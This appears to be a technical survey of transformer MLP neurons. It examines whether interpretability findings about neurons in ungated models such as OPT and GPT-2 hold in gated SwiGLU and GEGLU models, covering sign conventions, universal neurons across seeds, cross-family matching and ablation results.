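# Do neuron-level interpretability findings transfer across transformers with different activation functions?

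## Neurons, activation functions and the findings in question

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network arrives at these scores. One method is to study individual neurons to find which texts make a neuron respond and how that response affects the prediction. Much of what researchers know about single neurons comes from models such as OPT and GPT-2, in which a neuron responds to one number. In most models released since, a neuron multiplies two numbers together, and it is not obvious that findings about the simpler neurons carry over.

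### The residual stream and the MLP layer

For each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer takes the running vector as input and adds to it instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call it the residual stream, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes it.

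Each layer of a standard transformer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN). Attention carries information from one token to another by reading from the current and earlier positions, while the MLP reads only the current position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows this difference in formulas.

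An MLP layer consists of neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer, not a coordinate of the residual stream. In the simpler design it has two weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: input weights w_in, with which it reads, and output weights w_out, with which it writes. The neuron takes the dot product of w_in with the residual stream x, which is large when x points in the direction of w_in. This number is the pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, turns it into the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds its output weights, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream:

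σ(w_in · x) · w_out

The layer's output is the sum of these terms over all its neurons. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, describe the two vectors as a reader, which determines when the neuron responds, and a writer, which determines what it adds. They connect this to an older view of the MLP layer as a memory, with readers as keys and writers as stored values. Only a shared index links a reader to its writer. Shuffling the writers among the readers would leave every statistic of either set alone unchanged, but the layer could then compute something quite different.

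*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with 52 layers, a residual stream of 6,656 numbers and 19,968 neurons per layer, or slightly over a million neurons in total.

The formula leaves out bias terms and normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters the MLP layer. Most authors leave these out too, since neighbouring weights can absorb most of the effect. The omission matters more in Gemma-2, which also normalizes the MLP layer's output. A table in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a Gemma-2 neuron's output direction as w_out multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by a learned vector. Anyone who compares raw output weights across model families has to account for this scaling.

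### Activation functions of a single number

An ungated neuron is one whose activation depends on a single reading, as in the formula above. Three activation functions matter for these neurons. In the table, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and sigmoid(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Function | Formula | At x = −3 | At x = −1 | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
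|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a random mask. Multiply the input by one with probability Φ(x) and by zero otherwise, and the average result is x · Φ(x). ReLU thus keeps or discards a number according to its sign, whereas GELU weights it by its size. The same paper gives x · sigmoid(x) the name SiLU, and many papers still use that name for what others call Swish. (Swish in general has an adjustable constant inside the sigmoid; language models normally set it to one.)

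ReLU, GELU and Swish all stay close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. They differ for inputs just below zero, where GELU falls to about −0.17 and Swish to about −0.28, while ReLU never goes negative. A ReLU neuron can therefore only add its output weights to the residual stream, while a GELU neuron can also subtract a small fraction of them. If an ungated neuron's output weights lower a token's score, a strong response from that neuron always lowers that score.

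### Gated neurons

A gated neuron reads the residual stream twice. Besides w_in it has gate weights w_gate, and only the gate reading passes through the nonlinear function. The input reading then multiplies the result. With Swish as the nonlinear function the design has the name SwiGLU, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, write what one neuron adds to the residual stream as

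Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

GEGLU is the same with GELU in place of Swish. The "GLU" in both names stands for gated linear unit.

Suppose the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 2. Swish(3) is 2.858, so the neuron adds 5.716 times w_out. If the input reading is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts 5.716 times w_out, and every token score it raised before now falls by the same amount. With a gate reading of −1, the effects are weaker and the signs swap, so an input reading of 2 gives an activation of −0.538 and an input reading of −2 gives +0.538. Of the four possible sign combinations of the two readings, two add the output weights and two subtract them.

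The sign of a gated neuron's output weights also means little by itself. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The same reversal would change a ReLU neuron's behaviour. Calling a gated neuron a suppressor of some token therefore requires knowing which sign combination occurs when it responds, or at least how w_out relates to w_in.

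Papers use conflicting names for these matrices. The original comparison of gated layers, discussed below, calls them W, V and W2. Later work mostly uses the names from the Llama code, as *Prox* (2026) does. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) numbers the matrices before giving them the Llama names.

| Role of the vector | Name | Llama-style name | Original letter | Numbered |
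|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its reading passes through the nonlinear function | w_gate | gate | W | W(1) |
| Its reading multiplies the result | w_in | up | V | W(2) |
| Writes to the residual stream | w_out | down | W2 | W(3) |

Some papers' terminology matches none of the columns. *MosaicBERT* (2023) describes V, the matrix without a nonlinear function, as the one that does the gating. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) uses the term "gate activations" for Phi-2, whose neurons are ungated. The name w_in can also mislead. It supplies the number that enters the nonlinear function in an ungated neuron, but w_gate does this in a gated one. A comparison of "input weights" across the two designs therefore matches vectors that have the same name but only partly the same role.

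### From output weights to tokens

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the residual stream with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token. Since a neuron's contribution is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, a researcher can multiply the neuron's w_out by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens get the highest scores. This method, called vocabulary projection, requires no text.

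Take a residual stream of only two numbers, a vocabulary of four tokens and a neuron with w_out = (1, −0.5).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Dot product with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| again | (2, 0) | 2 |
| anew | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| table | (0, 2) | −1 |
| river | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |

With an activation of 2, the neuron adds 4 to the logit of "again" and subtracts 3 from that of "river". With an activation of −2, it does the reverse. Gerstner and Schütze describe a real neuron that resembles this one in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its output weights lie closest to "again" and a few similar tokens. Researchers project reading vectors in the same way, and both of this neuron's reading vectors correspond to the opposite direction, "minus again".

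Vocabulary projection treats a neuron's contribution as if it reached the end of the model unchanged, but later layers take that contribution as input and may respond to it. A projection onto clear tokens is therefore weaker evidence about the prediction for an early neuron than for one in the last layer. Oh and colleagues correct the projection for the final normalization and list the sixteen highest-scoring and sixteen lowest-scoring tokens. They also compare the projection with the effect of removing the neuron, because later layers can cancel what the neuron adds to the logits.

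### Why models adopted gating, and which models did

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016, with a sigmoid as the nonlinear function. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put several variants into the MLP layers of T5, a Google model that fills in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ungated one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per gated layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with Swish. Two gated variants, GEGLU and SwiGLU, reached 1.633 and 1.636.

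These gaps of about 0.04 are several times the variation between repeated shorter runs, whose standard deviation was at most 0.01. The advantage was less consistent after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, where Shazeer calls the results noisy. A variant that multiplies two linear projections, with no nonlinear function, scored 1.648 and beat all three ungated functions. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the multiplication and little from the choice of activation function.

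Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. One explanation, proposed by Queiruga in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, is that the product gives the layer a squared term, which makes its error on function-fitting problems fall as the inverse cube of the number of parameters, compared with the inverse square for ungated layers.

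Developers adopted SwiGLU without waiting for a theory. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces the spread of SwiGLU from Shazeer's comparison to Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. The model families that matter most for research on neurons divide by activation function as follows.

| Activation function | Kind of neuron | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ungated | OPT (Meta) |
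| GELU | ungated | GPT-2 (OpenAI), Pythia (EleutherAI), Phi up to Phi-2 (Microsoft) |
| SwiGLU | gated | Llama (Meta), Mistral (Mistral AI), Qwen (Alibaba), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |
| GEGLU | gated | Gemma (Google) |

A model's family name and release date don't reliably show whether it is gated. Phi-2 uses ungated GELU, but *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) counts Phi-3-mini among the gated models. OPT, Pythia and Phi-2 are all ungated, even though they came out after Shazeer's paper.

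Among the open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, gating is the norm. *Prox* names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant, and Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey updated in April 2026, likewise finds that it has replaced functions such as GELU. Google has stayed with GEGLU, at least in the small Gemma-4-E2B, according to *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), which adapts that model to Assamese. Some developers now alter the gated function itself to keep training stable. *PowLU* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a clipped version and with a new function in models of up to 124 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a function called SiTU, for which *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula, with g the gate reading and u the input reading:

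[4 · tanh(g/4) · sigmoid(g)] · [25 · tanh(u/25)]

For small readings this is almost exactly SwiGLU. For large ones it levels off, so that no activation can exceed 100 in size.

The architecture around neurons has changed more than the activation function. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups (experts) and runs only some of them for each token. Each such layer has 896 experts of 3,072 neurons each, from which a router picks 16, and two further experts that always run. The 896 experts read a compressed version of the residual stream, at half its width. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another mixture-of-experts design, in which the residual stream consists of several parallel vectors and each layer reads a learned mixture of them. The description of a neuron as reading from and writing to a single residual vector needs adjusting for both models.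 Research on individual neurons has mostly used smaller models without experts, and its results may not apply to these newer designs.

### The findings in question

Three findings from ungated models concern where certain neurons sit and what they suppress. Voita and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the early layers of OPT that detect particular tokens and then suppress those same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), working mainly on GPT-2, described late-layer neurons that raise or lower the scores of a small set of possible next tokens. They also found neurons in GPT-2, mostly in the earlier layers, whose output weights point against their input weights.

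In 2025 Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 gated models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GEGLU, and questioned how general the earlier findings are. Their comparison is hard to interpret. The word "suppression" can refer to three different operations: lowering the score of the token just read, lowering the score of a candidate for the next token, and weakening a direction in the residual stream. The methods also differ, since Voita and colleagues relied on recorded activations and the 2025 comparison used weights. Besides the activation function, OPT and GPT-2 differ from Llama and Gemma in training data and size, among other things. Once each of the three findings is defined exactly, which of them hold in gated models, and is the activation function responsible where they fail?

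## What counts as transfer, and what survives a change of random seed

A token detector is a neuron that activates if and only if the current token is one of a few tokens. The statement "token detectors transfer from OPT to Llama" could mean that a particular detector in OPT has a counterpart in Llama that activates on the same text. It could also mean that Llama has a sizeable population of token detectors, whichever tokens they detect. Transfer of layer placement would also require this population to sit at the same relative depth in both models, and transfer of causal effect would require that removing such neurons changes both models' predictions in the same way.

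Any of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose model A has 500 token detectors, all in its first two layers, including one for "again". Removing a detector raises the score of the token it detects, so the detectors suppress their own tokens. The table compares A with three other imaginary models.

| Model | What it contains | Carries over from A | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
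| B | One neuron that activates exactly when A's "again" detector does, and no other token detectors | The individual neuron | The kind, as a population |
| C | 500 token detectors, spread evenly over all layers | The kind | Its layer placement |
| D | 500 token detectors in the first two layers, but removing one lowers the score of its token | The layer placement | The causal effect |

To show that a kind of neuron exists in both models, researchers need a definition that fits both. Gerstner and Schütze note that the usual definitions of neuron roles, which come from ungated models, need a threshold or some adaptation for gated ones. Researchers also need to test causal effect separately, because similar components can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) separates the question of whether components match from the question of whether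 they have the same effect. It does this for features, which are directions that an auxiliary network extracts from a model's activations. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of matched features that also passed a test of their effect on the output was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### The baseline: changing only the seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. If a neuron has no counterpart in a second model with the same architecture, activation function and training data but a different seed, the lack of one in a gated model is not evidence that gating matters.

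Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. For five GPT-2 models with different random seeds at each of two sizes, they recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four. The correlation is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

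With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can have a substantial correlation even if no true counterpart exists. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Each resulting value is a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The layer keeps nearly all its information, but that information no longer lines up with individual neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is

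ϱ(i) = average over the other models m of [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j) ]

Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation with neuron j of model m, ρ̄(i, j) is the correlation with mixture j, and each maximum runs over all j. If a neuron's maximum correlations average 0.80 with neurons in the other four models and 0.25 with mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, though they concede that no threshold is principled.

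| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| GPT2-small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

(For GPT2-medium they also give a count of 1,253 neurons, which works out at 1.27%.)

Even under the most favourable conditions, only about 1 to 5% of neurons have a close counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this share may fall as models grow, but size can't explain the gap between GPT2-small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and neurons. Both also use GELU, though they differ in training data, the encoding of token positions and dropout (the random zeroing of values during training). Universality can therefore differ threefold between models with the same activation function, and a comparison between an ungated and a gated family has to allow for that.

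Neurons that recur in one sibling model tend to recur in all of them. For universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best correlation in the most similar sibling was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. A neuron's best match also tended to sit at a similar depth, so layer placement survives a change of seed for individual neurons too. Universal neurons have unusually large weights and are rarely active, but occasionally respond very strongly. The pre-activations of other neurons are roughly normally distributed, as expected of neurons that respond to a mixture of many things.

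To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels tokens by some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label accounts for. The most common family was unigram neurons, which activate on one word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. They include neurons for individual letters, covering 18 of the 26 in the English alphabet. Previous-token neurons respond to properties of the token before the current one, such as whether it contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and appear throughout the network. Topic neurons respond to subjects or types of text, such as medical abstracts, places in Canada or writing in languages other than English. Positional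 neurons respond to a token's place in the text.

A kind of neuron can recur across seeds far more reliably than the individual neurons of that kind. In GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M, almost all the neurons that are active most of the time have output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights. These neurons are mainly in the first quarter of the network, but their excess correlations are small. Similarly, neuron roles defined by output weights have nearly the same distribution over layers in all five GPT2-medium models. The low share of universal neurons is therefore not evidence that kinds of neuron, or the layers where they occur, fail to transfer.

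Gurnee and colleagues' models have at most 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides a larger set of models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, which would allow a much broader baseline. Some other components are also consistent across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that in every seed of Pythia-14M, attention heads that attend to the previous token appear at roughly the same point in training.

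### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them does

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to five GPT2-small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25, 50 and 75% of the full run). The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
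| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of the universal neurons were in place by the first checkpoint. Without an earlier one, we can't tell when in the first quarter of training they formed. In the table, moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share of universal neurons. These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because Nandan and colleagues used only 5 million tokens and judged universality separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over four.

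Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, and turnover was highest in the lower middle layers.

Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of universal neurons to zero. This raised the model's loss (its prediction error) and shifted its output probabilities much more than removing non-universal neurons did, with the greatest damage in the first layer. They also write that removing all non-universal neurons barely changed the predictions. That would mean GPT-2 works almost normally without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They may have removed only a sample, since elsewhere they call these neurons controls. The safer conclusion is that universal neurons have a disproportionately large effect for their number. The experiment also doesn't establish that causal effects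 carry over between seeds. Testing that would require removing a neuron and its counterpart, each from its own model, and checking whether the same token scores change.

### Correlating an ungated neuron with a gated one

Comparing models with different kinds of neurons raises several problems, one of which is that the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but flips the sign of every recorded activation. A correlation of 0.9 then becomes −0.9, and a search for the highest correlation misses the pair. Taking the absolute value of the correlation solves this.

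The absolute value does not help with a gated neuron that uses both signs. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 5 on "again", −5 on "river" and 0 on everything else, and both words are rare and equally common. A ReLU neuron with an activation of 5 on "again" and 0 elsewhere matches half of this behaviour perfectly, but the correlation between the two neurons is only about 0.71. Subtracting the control could easily bring that below 0.5. An ungated model might need two neurons to reproduce both responses, and a method that pairs neurons one to one can't detect such a match.

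Researchers also have to choose which value to record for a gated neuron. The full activation determines the neuron's output. The gate factor alone, Swish(w_gate · x), is closer to an ungated neuron's activation but leaves out the input projection it multiplies.

Finally, different model families split text into different tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues named as an obstacle to comparing them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text only where both tokenizers place a boundary, then averages each neuron's activations within each piece. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappy" whole and the other splits it into "un" and "happy", the comparison uses the whole word. A neuron in the second model with an activation of 0 on "un" and 6 on "happy" then counts as 3, so the averaging obscures responses to single tokens.

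### Matches across model families

Dravid and colleagues ran the broadest search for shared neurons so far. They compared OPT (ReLU), GPT-2 and Pythia (GELU), and Qwen2.5 (SwiGLU) on roughly 10 million tokens from the Pile, using models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model.

The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to 40% of what it was. The pattern also held for neurons shared by all three of Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, which is the best evidence that some individual neurons recur across ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, only 20 to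 100 matches remained, and that number did not grow systematically.

The shuffling rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the matches are close. Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons can count as a match. Their counts therefore can't be compared with the 1 to 5% from GPT-2 to measure how much a change of architecture reduces transfer.

It is also unclear how they treated gated neurons, because they define activation by the ungated formula and do not specify which number they took from Qwen2.5. If it was the full activation, their signed correlation would miss counterparts with reversed signs, and the true number of matches could be considerably higher. If it was only the gate's factor, a match means two neurons respond in the same places, but they may write opposite things.

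At least some matched neurons are highly specific. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B, which Dravid and colleagues found by matching with OPT, picked out the JavaScript functions in a collection of code in six languages with an F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy, of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection. Both models in that pair are ungated, however. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is more general. The output weights of its matched neurons single out small sets of tokens much more than those of unmatched neurons do, and increasingly so in larger models.

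Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that, under certain idealized conditions, each neuron comes to represent exactly one underlying variable. They inferred that neurons with a single, clear meaning should be the most likely to have counterparts in other networks. They tested this on GPT-2, Pythia-70m and the gated TinyLlama, using absolute correlations, which avoid the sign problem. They found the predicted relationship, though it was weaker than in vision models. The inputs were the 100,000 most common individual words on Wikipedia, so the test provides little evidence about neurons that depend on context, such as previous-token or topic neurons.

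Matching of this kind works poorly on single coordinates of the residual stream. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that the best matches between such coordinates across language models have a median absolute correlation of only 0.14. A likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful in a way that individual residual stream coordinates are not.

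Evidence on layer placement across model families is limited. Dravid and colleagues plotted the layers of the Pythia neurons that match OPT neurons. These neurons cluster in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, but their distribution differs at other model sizes. The analysis again involves two ungated families, and it pools neurons of every kind. To learn whether token detectors, for example, sit equally early in gated models, researchers have to identify them in each model separately and compare their depths.

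## When a neuron counts as active under ReLU, GELU and gated functions

Any claim about which texts activate a neuron depends on a rule for when the neuron counts as active. Under ReLU, a neuron with a pre-activation of zero or less has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to the layer's output. Checking for a positive pre-activation, a positive activation or a nonzero activation therefore picks out the same tokens. Under GELU, Swish and gated functions, these three checks don't all pick out the same tokens.

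### Small negative activations in ungated neurons

GELU and Swish equal zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero. As the pre-activation drops below zero, GELU falls to a minimum of −0.170 at about −0.75 and climbs back towards zero. Swish falls to −0.278 at about −1.28 and climbs back much more slowly. At a pre-activation of −4, GELU is −0.0001, while Swish is still −0.072.

A positive activation in a GELU neuron still means a positive pre-activation, so testing for a positive activation works as it does for ReLU. Testing for a nonzero activation does not, because nearly every GELU neuron would pass on nearly every token. Dead neurons are harder to define for the same reason. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT, which uses ReLU, whose activation is zero on every token of a large sample. A GELU neuron can only stay close to zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold.

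Negative pre-activations can also carry information. For pre-activations of −0.5 and −4, GELU gives −0.154 and −0.0001, while ReLU gives zero for both. A GELU neuron can therefore respond differently to two tokens even though neither makes it active in the ReLU sense. However, the activation alone does not always determine the pre-activation. Swish, for example, is about −0.142 at both −3 and −0.34.

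Researchers have often ignored these small values. Gerstner and Schütze quote Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2023 called GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU" but also asked for case studies of mechanisms that use its negative values.

### The four sign combinations of a gated neuron

In a gated neuron, the small negative values occur in the gate factor, Swish(w_gate · x). The neuron multiplies this factor by the input reading. The table gives a worked example of each sign combination.

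| Gate reading | Input reading | Gate factor | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 | adds w_out strongly |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 | subtracts w_out strongly |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts w_out weakly |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | adds w_out weakly |

The neuron is active in the first and last rows if "active" means a positive activation, and in the first two rows if it means a positive gate reading. The first two rows also count as active if the word means an activation larger than 1 in size, but only because of the numbers in this example. When the gate reading is negative, the gate factor is at most 0.278 in size, but the input reading has no such limit. A gate reading of −1 with an input reading of 10 gives an activation of −2.7, which is larger in size than many activations from positive gate readings.

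*Closed Gates Leak* calls a gate closed when its value before the activation function is zero or negative. In ten gated models, between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a given token. Neurons with closed gates would contribute nothing under ReLU, but under Swish or GELU nearly all of them make a small contribution, and these contributions can add up when many point in similar directions.

### Why the sign of a gated activation is a convention

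Take a neuron with weights w_gate, w_in and w_out, and a twin with weights w_gate, −w_in and −w_out. For any residual stream x, the twin writes

Swish(w_gate · x) · (−w_in · x) · (−w_out) = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

which is exactly what the original writes. Replacing one with the other cannot change any prediction of the model. The proof needs only that reversing w_in reverses the factor that depends on it, so it also covers GEGLU. It even covers the function in Kimi K3, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u).

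The recorded activations do change sign, however. If the original neuron has a positive activation on 10% of tokens, its twin has one on the other 90%, even though the two neurons do the same thing. So if "active" means a positive activation, "this neuron is active on 10% of tokens" has no fixed meaning in a gated model. For example, Gerstner and Schütze report the same OLMo neuron with opposite signs in their two papers.

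Researchers can agree on a convention, such as choosing the sign of w_in that makes its dot product with w_gate positive. This makes results reproducible, but the sign often still won't be meaningful. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two reading vectors of most gated neurons are close to orthogonal, so a tiny change in either could reverse the choice of sign.

The sign of the gate reading matters, because reversing both w_gate and w_out changes the neuron's output. For example, a neuron with a gate reading of 2 and an input reading of 3 adds 5.3 times w_out. After the reversal, the gate factor becomes Swish(−2) = −0.24, and the neuron adds only 0.72 times the original w_out.

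The symmetry thus swaps the labels of sign combinations in pairs. If both readings are positive in the original, the twin has a positive gate reading and a negative input reading. The strength of the response and the vector the neuron writes (the activation times w_out) stay the same, so comparisons between models should use these.

### Recording the sign combinations separately

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running a model on a large sample of text and collecting the examples with the highest activations. For a gated neuron, this list shows only one of the two sign combinations that produce strong activations, the one where the gate and linear readings are both positive. Adding the most negative activations brings in the other, where the gate reading is positive and the linear reading is negative. Cases with a negative gate reading remain mostly hidden because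 their activations are usually much smaller.

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to analyze the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B-0424 on just over 20 million tokens from Dolma, the text collection used to train OLMo, in 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each. They counted how often each sign combination occurs for every neuron. For each combination, they also recorded the averages and the 16 most extreme values of the gate reading, the gate factor, the input reading and the activation. A text can appear only once in each list of extremes, so a single repetitive text cannot fill the list. The run took about five days on one A100 GPU.

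Their website displays these statistics with text examples for a few selected neurons. For one neuron in the last layer, activations range from −5.12 to 3.48. Those with two negative readings never exceed 1.58, so an ordinary list of top activations would have missed them, yet they have the clearest meaning. The published data cover only one model, and the tool does not handle mixture-of-experts models.

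Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, simplify the problem by considering only strong activations. For a large positive gate reading g, Swish(g) is almost equal to g, so the activation is close to the product of g and the input reading u. That product can be rewritten as a difference of squares:

g · u = ¼ · [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

Since g + u is the reading along w_gate + w_in, the activation is strongly positive when the residual stream points along that sum. It is strongly negative when the residual stream points along the difference, w_gate − w_in. If the two reading vectors are orthogonal and equally long, their sum and difference are also orthogonal, so the neuron responds to two unrelated directions and writes opposite vectors for them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation.

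Evidence for this split comes from transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output using only a few active features at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose weights match those of a single neuron. In a transcoder for the gated model Gemma 3 4B, most matched neurons had only a few such features (median two), typically one for each sign of the activation. Training did not require the transcoder to separate the signs, so the neuron appears to have a distinct function for each.

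### Removing the negative readings of a few neurons

Weak activations might be a side effect of using smooth functions, with no role in the model's predictions. Kong, Ning and colleagues tested this in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025; ICLR 2026) by removing them from a small group of neurons in the gated models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and in the ungated Pythia models.

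They selected neurons by the distribution of their pre-activations. For each neuron, they recorded the pre-activation (in gated models, the gate reading) on every token of the WikiText-2 test set and rescaled the values to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which is the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the greatest distance in each layer are called Wasserstein neurons.

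An unusual distribution matters because neurons that have one, called Wasserstein neurons, often give very different readings for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this directly by sampling pairs of tokens and dividing the difference between the two readings by the distance between the two inputs. In Llama, they compared the top 1% of neurons by this measure with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. Of all the neurons on at least one list, 67 to 83% were on both, depending on the layer. Selecting neurons by the direct measure led to the same qualitative results.

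The intervention replaces every negative pre-activation of the selected neurons with zero. In a gated neuron, this sets the gate factor to zero, so the neuron outputs nothing for the two sign combinations with a negative gate pre-activation and behaves normally for the other two. Applying the intervention to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and applying it to 5% doubled Qwen's. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Applying it to the same number of randomly selected neurons had a much smaller effect.

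Any sufficiently damaged model will make grammatical mistakes, so Kong and colleagues also needed a control with the same overall damage. They applied the intervention to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, increasing their number until perplexity rose as much as it did with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. That took about 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 20% in Qwen, and 35 or 40% in Llama (the paper gives both figures).

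They tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model scores a point if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. In the table, "other tasks" is the average score on eight benchmarks of reading, reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Same perplexity | 1% random |
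|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other tasks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other tasks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

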